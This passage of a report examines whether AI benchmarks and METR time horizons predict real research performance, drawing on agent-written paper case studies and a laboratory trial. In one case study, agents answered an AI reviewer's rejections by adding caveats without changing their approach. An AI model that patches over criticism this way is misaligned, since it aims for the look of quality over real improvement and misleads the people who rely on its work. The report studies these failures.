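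An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. It is unclear whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Finding out would require testing it on good papers too.

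Several of the failures involved skills that METR's tasks seldom require. The agents misjudged what would count as a worthwhile answer and managed limited resources badly, leaving more than half of the money for the model unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Its paper had many of the same faults, so the original software is unlikely to be the main cause of them.

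Two case studies can't show how often agents fail at such work. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both of two chosen at random a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents knew they were being evaluated and had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

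No human researcher attempted the questions under the same conditions either. The original authors had spent months on them, so the study shows that the agents fell short of the standard for publication, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better in six days. Still, the reviewers objected to basic errors of reasoning and design, which are hard to attribute to a difference in taste.

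METR has since added open-ended tasks to its own tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a program can check. But METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with those of Kirgis and colleagues, and they come from a different organisation.

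### Tests that did predict

Models' good results on programming benchmarks carried over to those case studies, where agents handled the programming in two real research projects, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. An earlier agent in the same research programme had built and released an iPhone app. However, none of this shows that a model with a higher benchmark score is a better research engineer. Showing that would require comparing many models' benchmark scores with their performance on real research engineering.

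Test results predict other test results more precisely than they predict performance on real tasks. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared models' combined benchmark scores with their METR horizons. Among 14 reasoning models, the relationship was very close (R² = 0.977). Before METR published a result for Mythos Preview, Donahue used this relationship to predict a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours.

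METR's result of "at least 16" hours is compatible with this prediction, but also with the 87 hours that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had extrapolated for the same model. METR's tasks were not hard enough to show which prediction was closer. Even a perfect prediction would have shown only that the benchmarks and METR's test measure something in common, which may not be what an employer needs.

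The laboratory trial offers a better example of a test predicting real work, although the people took the test, not the models. Among participants with only the internet, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at one of the tasks (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). Among those with models, the odds ratio was almost the same (1.84, interval 0.94 to 3.62) but not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues looked at several possible predictors in this exploratory analysis, so one could have appeared to work by chance.

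If the finding holds up, a short test with no biology in it helped predict who would succeed in the laboratory. That is plausible, because the people who took the test were the ones who had to do the work. The models' biology scores came from tests that involved no beginners, so testing beginners and models together would better predict how beginners will do with a model.
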